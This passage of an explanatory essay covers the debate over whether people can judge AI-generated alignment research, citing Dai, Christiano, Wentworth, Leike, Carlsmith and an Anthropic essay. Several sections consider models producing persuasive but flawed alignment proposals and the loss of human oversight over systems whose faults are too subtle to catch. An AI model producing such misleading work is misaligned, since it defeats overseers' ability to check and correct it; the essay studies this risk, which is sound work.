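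Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, thought the danger was the opposite of the one Leike described. He expected it to be too easy to convince people, because they tend to accept informal arguments with hidden flaws, as the histories of philosophy and cryptography show. Paul Christiano replied that recognising a good encryption method is clearly easier than inventing one. Dai answered with the example of AES, the standard cipher. Cryptographers spent years discovering the attacks that a cipher must withstand, and Dai guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort. They still can't prove that it is secure. He said that finding a truly secure cipher would be trivial compared with working out how to recognise one.

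Dai's example suggests that the effort of evaluating research should include the time a field spends learning to judge it. Leike compares 12 hours of reviewing with 1,000 hours of writing, but reviewers rely on what their field learned over decades about what a good paper looks like. Alignment research is young, and its standards are still in dispute. Leike himself writes that the field largely disagrees about whether any given piece of conceptual work is progress.

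John Wentworth argued more abstractly that, of all the possible ten-page documents a human evaluator would consider good alignment proposals, vastly fewer should actually be good, because being good is a further, complicated condition. Christiano objected that the same argument would imply that almost all persuasive proposals by human authors are worthless, which is not the case. He thought it more useful to imagine delegating the work to clever people with no conscience. Wentworth answered that human authors can observe their own thinking, which gives them reasons to trust a proposal beyond how it looks.

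Another commenter illustrated the problem with invented numbers. If 2^200 possible documents would persuade a reviewer and 2^100 of those are correct, something other than persuasiveness has to narrow the choices by a factor of 2^100. Longer scrutiny would reduce the number of persuasive documents, perhaps to 2^150 if Christiano thought about a proposal for five years, but that is still far more than 2^100.

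Counting documents can't settle much, because neither people nor models pick them at random. Wentworth's argument is a reason to worry that bad proposals could increase more than good ones during training, but it gives no estimate of how fast they will increase.

Leike accepted more of this than his original essay might suggest. He distinguished the strong claim that people can avoid approving bad alignment proposals by themselves, which he thought was probably false, from the weaker claim that people with AI assistants are better at judging proposals than at producing them. He also noted that approving a bad proposal is much worse than missing a good one, because a model can always generate more proposals.

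Joe Carlsmith, whose essay on the subject treats evaluation as an early obstacle, avoids a single verdict by dividing the research into kinds:

- Some work aims to raise a score, and anyone can see whether the score went up.
- Much of it resembles ordinary experimental science. Researchers form a hypothesis about a model, test its predictions and revise it. They can run experiments on a model far faster than biologists can on an animal, and can inspect and change everything inside it.
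- Conceptual work makes no prediction that anyone can yet test and contains no proof to check. Examples are early proposals for scalable oversight and arguments that a new system will be safe. People can only think about such work and argue, and their record of reaching agreement that way, in philosophy or politics, is poor.

People can also check some conceptual ideas against measurements. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers could measure. Carlsmith hopes that AI can do the experimental work first and that the results will make the conceptual work easier to trust. He also points out that people often evaluate a process as well as its output. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still ask who wrote it and how other physicists checked it. For a model, that would mean studying how it reaches its conclusions,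 including on problems where people know the answer.

The automated researchers that AI companies ran in 2026 fit his division well. Anthropic's agents did far better than people on a problem with a score, although one of their leading methods made no clear difference to a production model. This is good evidence that AI can do the first kind of work and some of the second. It is hardly relevant to the third, because the company chose problems that didn't require anyone to judge an argument.

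*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, explains why the third kind may become unavoidable. People can still review what current models do and establish whether it was acceptable. They would lose that ground truth with a system much smarter than they are, because its actions could be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch. The essay supports automating alignment research but argues that people should keep working on the hardest parts themselves, because otherwise they won't know what they want the automated researcher to do or be able to give it useful feedback. Berg's circus managers, who became worse at recognising good acts after they stopped creating them, are a small piece of evidence for that advice.
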